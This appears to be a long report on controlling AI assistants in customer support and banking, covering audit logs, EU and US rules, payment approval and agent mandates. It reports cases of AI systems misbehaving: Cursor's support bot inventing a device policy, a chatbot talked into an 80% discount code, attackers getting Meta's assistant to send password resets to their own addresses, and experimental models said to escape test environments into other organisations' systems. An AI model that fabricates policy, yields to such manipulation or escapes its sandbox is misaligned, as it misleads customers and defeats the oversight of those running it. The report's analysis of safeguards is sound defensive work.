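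Zhao and colleagues prove that an assistant's own log can never by itself support the claim that every email it sent was approved. An assistant might send two approved emails and log both, or it might also send a third without approval and leave it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict, and "supported" would be wrong in the second case. Signing or anchoring the log doesn't help, because the missing email was never in it. Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence, just one email that was certainly sent and a complete record of approvals that doesn't include it.

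The shop could restate its policy as follows: under version 14 of the refund rules, a staff member approved the order and the amount before the assistant paid each refund above $100 in November. The payment company's statement would show which refunds went out, and the staff login system would show who approved them. The shop would need to give the assistant its own payment account to tell the assistant's refunds from those staff made by hand.

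Zhao and colleagues invented the email case as a teaching example, and it contains no measurements. It does show a gap in another IETF draft, on identity management for AI agents, which a working group issued in September 2026. The draft's minimum fields for an audit entry include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. An auditor with only those fields could see that the assistant sent an email but not whether anyone had approved sending it to that address.

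### Personal data and erasure

A log that can settle a refund dispute contains the customer's name, messages and perhaps photographs of her kitchen, and an independent record adds another copy of this data. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the independent record hold only the fields needed for the verdict, with limits on who can read it and how long the company keeps it.

Sharif's draft keeps personal data out of the log by storing fingerprints of inputs, outputs and arguments instead of the text. The accountant can use a fingerprint to confirm that a document is the original, but not to recover its contents. If the shop has lost the original, the fingerprint proves only that it existed. Sharif therefore tells companies that need the full text to keep it in a separate system with restricted access. Birkholz and colleagues keep prompts and outputs in the record itself and restrict access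 to it.

A fingerprint also doesn't hide a short value. The shop's order numbers have one letter and three digits, so only 26,000 are possible. Anyone who has the fingerprint of an order number can quickly compute all 26,000 fingerprints and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed fingerprints for identifiers. These need a secret key to compute, so an outsider can't try all the possibilities.

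Customers in the EU can sometimes require a company to erase their data, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. Sharif's draft replaces the entry with a tombstone, which records when and why the company deleted it and keeps the original's fingerprint so that the rest of the chain can still be checked. A dishonest company could use a tombstone to remove an awkward entry. Anyone reading the log could see that an entry was gone, but nobody could check the reason given.

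In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the full content sits outside the chain in encrypted form, so the company can erase it by destroying the key and leave the chain untouched. Each entry has its own key, computed from a key for the whole batch:

$$k_{t,i} = \text{HKDF}(K_t, \text{id}_i)$$

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, $K_t$ is the key for batch $t$ and $\text{id}_i$ identifies the entry. Deriving a key for each entry lets the shop give the accountant the key to a single refund. But deleting that key doesn't erase the entry, because anyone with $K_t$ can compute it again. The shop has to re-encrypt any of the other 99 entries it wants to keep, then destroy or replace the batch key. A separate random key for each customer would avoid this. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't promise that destroying a key satisfies EU data protection law. Whether it does may depend on the country and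 on what the remaining data reveal.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the AI Act, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the supplier and the organisation using it monitor how it works. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't require a hash chain or an independent record.

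A shop's refund assistant is probably not a high-risk system, but some systems in banking and healthcare are. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postpones these duties for suppliers to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the new dates and the same opening requirement. Sharif's draft gives August 2026 because it dates from March, before the change.

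A system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires suppliers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Birkholz and colleagues compare this with the payment-card industry's standard, which requires twelve months of logs with the latest three months immediately available, and with the rules for US federal cloud services, which require twelve months in active storage and another eighteen in an archive. Birkholz and colleagues' draft and Sharif's both recommend at least twelve months for high-risk systems.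 Banks have their own record-keeping rules, and hospitals must also log who opens a patient's record.

Technical standards that would fill in the details are nearly finished. At the end of September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The two individual IETF drafts are much further from becoming standards. The February version of Birkholz and colleagues' draft was due to expire on 29 August 2026, and the March version of Sharif's on 29 September. A company that adopts either format now should expect to change it.

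## Customer support

A support assistant can do harm just by writing something false, such as a promise that customers have 90 days to return a product. Restrictions on tool calls can't prevent this, so companies also have to control what the assistant writes.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares after a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the site's chatbot answered that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the website, which said the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for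 the reduced fare within a week and was still asking for a partial refund in February 2023. An Air Canada employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. The customer had to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on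 it.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them. It had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

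The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its side poorly, but regulators have since taken the same view. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that a New Zealand business can be liable under existing fair-trading law if its chatbot promises a refund policy the business doesn't offer, even if the business bought the chatbot from another company.

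Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, although people often cite the case as an example of a language model inventing things. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note, points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have given an answer that an employee wrote and nobody updated.

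The chatbot could not have made this error if it had copied the rule from the airline's current policy page. Moffatt's screenshot of the conversation left no doubt about what the chatbot had said, but keeping that record only limited the harm. Restricting the chatbot's ability to issue refunds would have made no difference, because the harm was done when Moffatt bought the tickets.

### The policy that Cursor's support bot invented

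In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's programming assistant, were logged out whenever they switched devices. One of them wrote to support and got an email from "Sam" which, according to eWeek, said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes an email in which a support bot called Sam presented a fault that logged users out as a deliberate policy. No such policy existed. The supposed restriction gave customers a reason to leave, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions as the email spread among programmers. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company, apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating the bug.

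If Sam had been allowed to state policies only by quoting them, it would have had none to quote, and the question would have gone to a member of staff, who might have recognised the bug. An allowlist of tools would not have helped, but a label identifying Sam as a bot would have limited the damage by giving readers more reason to doubt the answer. A log would have helped Anysphere find and correct any other emails that made the same claim.

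### Controls on wording

The strictest control is to limit the model to approved answers. Staff write a reply to each common question, and the model only chooses which one to send. The model can't invent a policy, but it can still choose the wrong reply, and the replies go out of date. The company can link each reply to the relevant policy clause, so that the software withdraws the reply when the clause changes and restores it only after someone has checked it.

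A looser control lets the model write most of the message but not the policy wording. The model outputs a clause number, and the host program inserts the current text of that clause. Customers then get the exact wording, but the model may still pick a clause that doesn't apply or introduce it misleadingly (for example, with "Good news, you're covered").

Prices, dates and statements about completed actions can come from code in the same way. For the broken kettle, the model might write the first line below, and the host program would replace the marker in braces:

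```
Model:    I'm sorry your kettle arrived broken. {refund_status}
Program:  We refunded $40.00 to your card on 5 December.
```

The program inserts that sentence only if the payment system has confirmed the refund. Moneywise reports a case where such a rule would have helped. A customer asked a home-warranty company's chatbot for the maximum payout of $3,000 towards a new air conditioner. The chatbot agreed to "proceed with the payout option", but the payment didn't arrive.

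The last control is a check on the finished reply before the customer receives it. Code can extract amounts, percentages, dates and discount codes and compare them with the shop's records. A second model can look for promises and unsourced claims about policy. If a reply fails, the host program sends a fixed answer or hands the conversation to a person. The product must hold each reply until the check finishes, so customers can't watch the text appear as the model writes it.

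A check on figures could have passed Air Canada's answer, because the false part, the phrase about having already travelled, contains no figure. A check for promises could have passed Cursor's email, which contained no promise, only a description of how the product supposedly worked. A second model might have caught both errors, but only if it had been given the right policy. Kang and colleagues' airline tests showed that such models also make mistakes.

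A company can test its check before relying on it by taking a few hundred past replies that staff have found correct and inserting false statements into half of them. It then counts how many of the altered replies the check stops and how many of the correct ones. Some of the false statements should contain no numbers, since those are harder for code to find.

### Two offers that nobody approved

Code that fills in a price works only if it takes the price from the right place. *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot* (Currier, 2026) quotes the Canadian broadcaster CBC on Zack Giacomelli, who asked BMW Toronto to buy back his 2021 BMW. A chatbot called "Quinn" texted him, expressed sympathy and asked about the car. It then offered him C$27,162.79 and booked an appointment to complete the sale, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your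 toe*. The amount was exactly what he still owed on his car loan, which the chatbot had confused with the purchase price.

An employee noticed the offer and withdrew it. The Drive reports that Giacomelli learned only then that Quinn was a chatbot, and that the dealership would now pay at most C$20,000. The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC contacted it.

Checking only that C$27,162.79 appeared in the customer's records would not have stopped the offer, because the figure was genuine. To prevent the error, the program would have had to take every purchase price from the dealership's valuation or have an employee approve each offer before it went out. The employee's later review could only limit the harm, and it did so very little, since the dealership paid about C$7,000 more than it thought the car was worth. Restricting which tools Quinn could call would not have helped if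 booking appointments was part of its job.

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a discount offered by a small British business's chatbot in February 2026. The account is based on the owner's anonymous Reddit post, so it gives only one side. According to the owner, the chatbot had answered questions outside business hours for more than six months without trouble. Then a customer spent an hour persuading it to create a discount and keep raising it. The chatbot started at 25% off, went up to 80% and produced a discount code.

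The chatbot had made up the discount code, and the business's ordering system rejected it. The customer typed the code into the comments anyway and paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order, so the ordering system limited the loss to a cancelled sale and a dispute. Checking every code in a reply against the list of valid codes would have stopped this one before it reached the customer, but might not have caught a discount promised without a code. A gate on tool calls would not have helped, because the chatbot gave out the code without calling a tool.

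Hinojosa argues that businesses should have to honour such promises. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company is bound by what it leads customers to believe its agent may do, even if it privately told the agent otherwise. Hinojosa says this puts the cost of errors on the company, which chose the chatbot and can supervise it. Because apparent authority protects only reasonable beliefs, the argument is convincing for someone like Moffatt, who asked an ordinary question and got a plausible answer, but weaker for a customer who spends an hour talking a chatbot up to 80%.

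### Password resets for strangers

In the largest of these cases, the assistant changed something outside the conversation. In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant that could help people recover their Instagram accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how attackers asked the assistant to send a code to their own email address. It did, even though the address didn't belong to the account. With a reset link, the attackers could set a new password and read the owner's private messages.

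The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Meta reported 20,225 affected people, a figure that The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* treats as an upper limit.

In a notice quoted by Whittaker, Meta says that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in "a separate code path", which failed to compare the new address with the one on file. Press reports describe the same events as hackers tricking a chatbot. If Meta is right, a model that was harder to trick might not have helped, because the system relied on a code check that didn't work. That check still needed testing, and an obvious test would have been to request a reset to the wrong address. Meta had said at the launch that it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems,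 according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*.

Comparing two email addresses would have prevented the breach, and Meta promised to fix that check before relaunching the tool. A safer design leaves the address out of the tool call. If the function is `send_reset(account)` and code looks up the address, neither the model nor the customer can supply a different one. But some people need help because they have lost access to their old email, and they would need another way to prove who they are, probably with a member of staff.

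A second login factor, such as a code from the owner's phone, protected the accounts that used it. An alert on resets sent to addresses not on file could have shortened the attack. There should have been no such resets, but there were about 460 a day for more than six weeks if the attacks were spread evenly. Controls on the assistant's wording would not have helped, because it could truthfully say that it had sent the code as the attacker asked.

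Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links, but it continued to use AI for support. By August, it was directing outside developers to an AI assistant first, according to *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option* (Hutchinson, 2026).

### Dividing the work

Firms usually divide support work so that no important fact depends on the conversation alone. The shop could divide the kettle refund like this:

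| Part of the work | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Understand that "it came in bits" means a broken kettle | Model | Customers can describe a fault in any words |
| Establish who the customer is | Login system | Nothing typed in the chat should be able to change it |
| Check the owner, price, delivery date and earlier refunds | Code | The database holds exact answers |
| State the amount and date of the refund | Code | The payment record is the only good source |
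| Apologise and explain what happens next | Model | A fixed text would often miss the point |
| Decide refunds over $100, unclear photographs and lost logins | Staff | These need judgement or further proof |

Salesforce has moved its support products towards this division with Agent Script, a language that lets developers hard-code some steps. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* explains the move using the example of an assistant the company built to quiz its salespeople on new products. One day the questions covered the main selling points, and another day they focused on a minor technical detail from a 50-page document. The article compares such assistants to interns, who start with a script and get more freedom as they prove reliable.

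The comparison applies better to the conversation than to identity checks. A bank clerk with 20 years' experience still asks for identification, and it would be a mistake to stop checking email addresses because the assistant had behaved well for a year.

The same article describes a wording rule that was too strict. Salesforce's service assistant, told broadly to be helpful, began recommending competitors' software to Salesforce customers. The company then instructed it, "Never mention another company's product." This made the assistant useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's interest while remembering that it was a Salesforce employee, and reports that this worked.

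Although the article argues for scripts, the successful fix replaced a fixed rule with judgement. That was reasonable because a ban on naming products blocks explanations of how to connect to a competitor's product as well as recommendations of it, and a bad recommendation would at worst lose Salesforce a sale. The company gives no error rates for any of the three versions. It found both problems by watching real customers, which would be much too risky for password resets.

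### Whether Salesforce lost confidence in language models

In late 2025, the news site The Information reported that Salesforce was relying less on language models in Agentforce, its product for building assistants. It quoted Sanjana Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, as saying the company had "more trust in the LLM a year ago". In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Morgan asked Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, about this. Thattai rejected that interpretation, saying that the company had held from the start that "the LLM alone is not sufficient", and that it was giving customers more control.

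They disagree much less about the technology than about whether Salesforce changed its mind. Thattai told Morgan that models can reason less consistently as processes get more complex, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in financial services or healthcare. He gave the example of Adecco, a recruitment company, where the model talks to job candidates but the steps for assessing them have to be followed exactly. Salesforce now gives the model less control over such steps. It also sells the scripting tools it says customers need, so its account of the problem is partly a sales argument.

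Morgan also reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company's assistants were about 93% accurate. If that meant 93% of conversations, a company with 10,000 conversations a day would get 700 of them wrong. The figure is Salesforce's own, and it doesn't measure how many customers had their problem solved, reached a person or had to come back. Salesforce also said that more than 18,500 customers were adopting or deploying Agentforce, but that count measures sales rather than results.

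### When customers can't reach a person

An assistant that makes no false promises and no wrong payments can still fail its customers. Melanie Warrick, the cofounder of a healthcare AI company, told Goldman that an error in Cursor never cleared and that support sent her the same canned reply several times. She stopped using the product. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a comment on customer-service rules that New York City proposed in October 2026. The commenter was returning a call from their pharmacy and had to shout at an AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message. They would have settled for voicemail rather than a direct line to a person.

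A company can count such failures as successes in its statistics. Suppose 1,000 customers contact the shop's assistant in a week and it hands 150 of them to staff. The shop could report that the assistant resolved the other 850 conversations, or 85%. But if 100 of those customers gave up partway and another 120 wrote again about the same problem, the assistant resolved at most 630, or 63%. Warrick's conversations could count as resolved under the first method. A resolution rate means little unless the company says who measured it, how it counted customers who gave up, and how long it waited to see whether customers wrote again.

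From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers who ask for a person instead of a bot within 15 minutes, or else call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica, adds that the business can schedule the conversation within one business day.

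Under such a rule, the shop can no longer decide every handover by comparing the cost of an error with the cost of staff time, because a customer who asks for a person is entitled to one regardless of the model's confidence. If 60 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes ten minutes, ten employees would have to talk without a break to keep up, and they could never clear the queue left by a busy spell. The shop would also need a few more than ten employees and a way to book calls for the next day.

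Code should handle the request through a button or a keypad option, because a model that has to recognise the request may offer the customer one more solution instead.

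## Banking

A bank that adds a language model to its app already has most of the controls it needs, whereas the shop had to devise its own refund limits. Long before chatbots, banks capped payments, required a second person to approve large ones, compared payees with sanctions lists and made customers prove who they were. The payment system applies these checks whether an instruction comes from a form, a phone call or a model.

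### One transfer through the bank's checks

Suppose Jonas, who banks in Germany, types "send Anna the 450 I owe her for the cabin" into his bank's app. The model has to work out what he means. He wants to make a transfer, the amount is €450, and Anna is somebody he has paid before. His saved payees include Anna Keller and Anna Vogt, so the model asks which one. When he answers, it outputs:

`{"tool": "prepare_transfer", "arguments": {"payee_id": "P-07", "amount": 450.00}}`

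The function prepares a transfer but doesn't send it, and it has no argument for an account number. Code looks up the number saved under P-07, so the model can pick the wrong Anna but can't make up a recipient.

Code then checks the balance and the daily limit. Jonas may send €2,000 a day and has already sent €900, so the new total of €1,350 is allowed. If the total exceeded the limit, the model could explain how to raise it, but raising it must be a separate action with its own authentication. Otherwise a thief with Jonas's phone could ask for a higher limit. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account and warn the customer if the names differ.

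Next, the app shows Jonas "Pay €450.00 to Anna Keller", and he approves with his fingerprint. The app takes this text from the prepared transfer and not from the model's reply. Under the technical standards for the EU's second Payment Services Directive, the approval must produce a code that is specific to the amount and the payee. One way to compute such a code is

$$c = \text{MAC}_k(\text{amount} \parallel \text{payee})$$

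where MAC, a message authentication code, is a function that combines the text with a secret key $k$. If anything changes the payee to Anna Vogt or the amount to €4,500 after Jonas approves, the bank computes a different code and rejects the payment. A "yes" typed in the chat has no such link to the payment, so the bank can't accept it as approval.

The standards exempt some transfers, including those between a customer's own accounts at the same bank and those to recipients on the customer's trusted list. Adding someone to that list therefore needs as much protection as a payment.

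The bank also screens the payee against lists of people and organisations it may not pay. Names have many spellings, so the program scores how similar two names are and stops the payment above a set score. This catches innocent people whose names resemble listed ones, and a compliance officer has to clear them. The model should have no tool for releasing a stopped payment, however good the customer's explanation. Banks also use statistical models to score payments for fraud, so some of their existing checks are inexact, but an exact rule determines what happens at each score.

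A wrong payment can pass all these checks. If the model had picked Anna Vogt without asking, the payment would have passed because she is a genuine payee, she is on no sanctions list, and the amount is within the limit. Jonas could stop it only by reading the approval screen. The screen would also show him a misheard amount, like the $15 that was stored as $50 in Salesforce's scripted transfer. It also lets him confirm an unfamiliar account, which AgentDojo's simulated users can't do.

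Companies add a second approver for payments. A bookkeeper might prepare a €30,000 supplier payment, which a director then releases. A language-model assistant can safely do the bookkeeper's part, because the director still compares the payment with the invoice. But if the director's own assistant, running on the same model, releases the payment, both assistants may make the same mistake about a forged invoice. The payment system would record two approvals even though no person had looked at the invoice, so the system needs a record of which logins belong to people.

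### Where three banks have drawn the line

Wells Fargo limits the language model in its assistant, Fargo, to working out what the customer means. Chintan Mehta, the bank's chief information officer, explained the design to VentureBeat in April 2025. The bank's own software transcribes speech and removes personal details, and a Google model then identifies what the customer wants and what it concerns. Other software fetches the data and carries out the request. Customers can use Fargo to pay bills and transfer money. It handled about 245 million interactions in 2024, though that number doesn't measure how often it understood customers correctly.

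The British bank Starling launched Starling Assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini, for personal accounts on 20 March 2026. According to The Paypers' *Starling Bank rolls out agentic AI financial assistant in the UK*, it can set up savings goals with automatic transfers, organise bill payments and divide money between spending pots. If the assistant misunderstands, customers can move money back from savings or a pot, but bill payments are riskier because the money leaves their accounts. Customers have to opt in, and Retail Banker International reports that their data stays in the bank's private cloud and isn't used to train outside models.

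Bank of America keeps an employee between the model and the customer. In July 2026 it added generative AI to EricaAssist, a tool for its call-centre staff. The tool summarises why a client is calling, gathers information and suggests next steps in under three seconds (Bacudo, 2026, *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls*). More than 18,000 employees use it, and the bank says it shortens calls by nearly a minute on average. If each employee took 40 calls a day, that would save up to 12,000 hours of work daily. The time saved doesn't show whether the suggestions were right, and an employee with a client on the line has little time to check them.

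These products may not be typical. In American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI*, Ravi Khokar of the consultancy Capgemini estimated in November 2025 that at most 10% of banks were running critical work on AI.

### Agents that customers bring themselves

A bank can choose which tools its own assistant can use, but customers have started to give their logins to other companies' agents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that large US banks had found such agents inside customer accounts. Most had the customer's permission, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some seemed to act independently of their instructions. The report relies largely on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

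An agent that uses a customer's login can do everything the customer can, because a password can't limit it to viewing the balance. The bank also struggles to tell whether the customer or an agent is acting, and whether an agent is following the customer's instructions. Tying each approval code to a specific payment helps if the code goes to a phone the agent can't operate, but helps much less if the agent also reads the customer's messages.

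Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restrict them. Most banks allow or plan to allow read-only access, which they already give to budgeting programs such as Quicken. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) likewise reports that agents may see accounts but can't move money on their own. Giving agents separate read-only access also lets a bank recognise an agent and cut it off without locking out the customer.

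It isn't always clear who pays for a software agent's mistake. US consumer-payment rules generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave their login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. A dispute may therefore depend on whether the agent, or the company that runs it, counts as a person under this rule.

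### Limits on the banks' own agents

Several large and mid-sized US banks have also become more careful with agents they built themselves, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report of 23 November. The changes followed incidents in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

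The banks are giving agents fewer credentials and limiting the systems and activities those credentials cover. They are separating agents from critical systems and keeping test environments apart from production systems. They are also limiting how long an agent can run and preventing it from accessing passwords and records. Reuters doesn't name the banks, and some of these details come from one or two sources.

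Unlike most of these controls, a time limit doesn't require anyone to predict the mistake. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) points out that an agent can create a hard-to-spot weakness while pursuing its assigned goal, and that the problem can grow as the agent continues. An agent that updates 50 records a minute can damage 3,000 in an hour and 72,000 in a day. The limit has to apply to the whole job, because otherwise the agent could continue in a new session.

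A bank has to give each agent separate credentials before it can restrict them. It can then withdraw one agent's access without affecting anyone else's, and its logs show which actions were the agent's. Banks are bringing agents into the programs that manage employees' access. BNY was early to do this. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by American Banker, it had 100 "digital employees" with their own logins and human managers.

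The banks are also planning how to operate if they have to shut an agent down. Suppose an agent sorts 6,000 payment queries a day and an employee can sort 100. Without the agent, the bank needs 60 people who still know how to do the work, or rules for deciding which queries can wait. The bank also has to find out which tasks the agent left unfinished. Mills reports that banks are making "day after" plans for securing and restoring customers' access.

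### Signed payment mandates

A shopping agent raises a harder problem than a transfer because the customer may be asleep when the agent finds something to buy. The merchant and the bank then need evidence that she wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, provides this evidence in signed records called mandates. As first published, it has three:

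| Mandate | What it states | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the agent may buy, within what limits and until when | The customer won't be present for the purchase |
| Cart | The exact goods, price and merchant | The customer approves a particular purchase |
| Payment | That an agent took part and whether the customer was present | The bank and card network decide whether to approve |

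Suppose a customer wants a new kettle before the weekend and leaves the search to her agent. Her intent mandate, in simplified form, might be:

```
buy:      one stainless-steel electric kettle
limit:    $60 including delivery
expires:  11 December 2026, 18:00
signed:   customer's key, on her phone
```

She signs with a private key that stays on her phone, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For a message $m$, a signature $\sigma$ and a public key $pk$, the check is

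$$\text{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) = \text{true}$$

This holds only if somebody used her private key to sign exactly that message. If the agent changes $60 to $90, the check fails.

When the agent finds a kettle for $54, the merchant can check the signature, the expiry time and the price, and can ask the customer to confirm if it isn't sure the kettle fits her request. If she is present for the purchase, the merchant signs the cart first, which commits it to the goods and the price, and then she signs it too. In both cases the bank applies its own limits and fraud checks, because a valid mandate doesn't oblige it to pay.

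When a customer signs a cart, there is little to dispute except whether she controlled her key and whether the right goods arrived. A signed intent leaves more room for dispute. Suppose she asked for a "stainless-steel" kettle and the agent bought a plastic one with a steel rim. The price was within the limit and the signature is valid, but she can reasonably object that this is not what she asked for, and somebody then has to judge what "stainless-steel" covers. She may also have signed wording that the agent drafted and she barely read, in which case her signature does not prove that the mandate describes what she wanted.

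Rival systems started with other parts of the problem. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, a merchant can receive a payment token that works only for that merchant and up to a maximum amount. This caps the loss, but a token alone doesn't record what the customer asked for. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has agents sign their web requests so that merchants can tell approved agents from other bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay ties payment tokens to particular agents. A merchant could reasonably want all of these safeguards, since a recognised agent with a valid token can still buy the wrong product.

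### What US supervisors expect

For 15 years, US banks managed the risk of their statistical models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

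The new model risk guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agents, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies also planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

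The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. For Jonas's transfer, it therefore covers the model that scores the payment for fraud, provided that model isn't generative, but not the language model or the code that checks his daily limit.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order issued in September, the framework uses "super intelligence" for what US law has until now called artificial intelligence. It groups 16 areas of control under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the possible effects of its failure and how much authority it has. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that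 only helps with internal drafts.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank might document before launch: what the agent is for, who may call it, which data and systems it may use, which actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. The OCC separates approval before an action from monitoring by someone able to intervene. Jonas's fingerprint is an example of prior approval. For more consequential agents, a bank may also test how it would contain and suspend them, and plan for outside agents that contact it through its website or phone lines. The framework creates no new requirements, but it indicates what an examiner is likely to ask.

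*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that about 79% of US banks also answer to state agencies, whose umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. Examiners were already asking banks about AI before this guidance appeared. In June, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express, 2026), a Reuters story, described questions about data access, governance and outside vendors.

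Rules on records are firmer. US rules against money laundering require a bank to keep details of each funds transfer of $3,000 or more for five years, whether a person or software prepared it. Securities brokers have to store many records either in a form that nobody can alter or, since 2023, in a system whose audit trail can recreate the original after any change. An assistant's built-in analytics screens may not qualify. *Control 2.6*, an individual's guide to Microsoft's tools, warns that the analytics in Copilot Studio don't meet the standard for unalterable records, so a broker has to copy what it needs into an approved archive.

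### The EU, the UK and Singapore

The main EU rules for a bank's assistant are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the bank's technology in general and has applied since January 2025. A bank has to send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking*, from Diagrid, which sells software for running agents, argues that raw logs are too slow for this because the bank needs to see within minutes which customers were affected and whether the agent finished or abandoned its work.

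For critical or important functions, DORA also requires the supplier's contract to give the bank and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". A bank that can't get those rights from a model's supplier shouldn't rely on that model to release payments, though it might still use the model to summarise documents.

The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. A lending assistant is therefore much more likely than a payment assistant to fall under Article 12's logging duty. Banks that supply high-risk systems keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

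The UK relies on general rules too. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for model risk, set out in its statement SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. Unlike the new US guidance, they don't exclude generative AI. The Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and pointed to existing duties. These require firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers and make named senior managers accountable for their areas. A bank whose assistant misdirects payments therefore can't shift responsibility to the model's supplier.

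In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI guidelines that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Banks would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it, and apply controls from development to retirement. They would have 12 months to adapt after the final version is issued.

### Whether the existing rules fit

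Critics argue that rules written for statistical models test the wrong thing when applied to agents. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* notes that the US guidance defines a model as something that produces an estimate. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with the actual one, but an agent produces actions, and the bank has to check whether each was authorised, limited and reversible. Christoph Bieselt, a designer at Dayy, argues in IT Finanzmagazin's *Ihr Audit-Log rettet Sie nicht* (2026) that an audit log records what happened, but an examiner also wants to know which actions were impossible and why. He doubts that German or Swiss supervisors would accept the explanation that the model interpreted its prompt that way at that moment.

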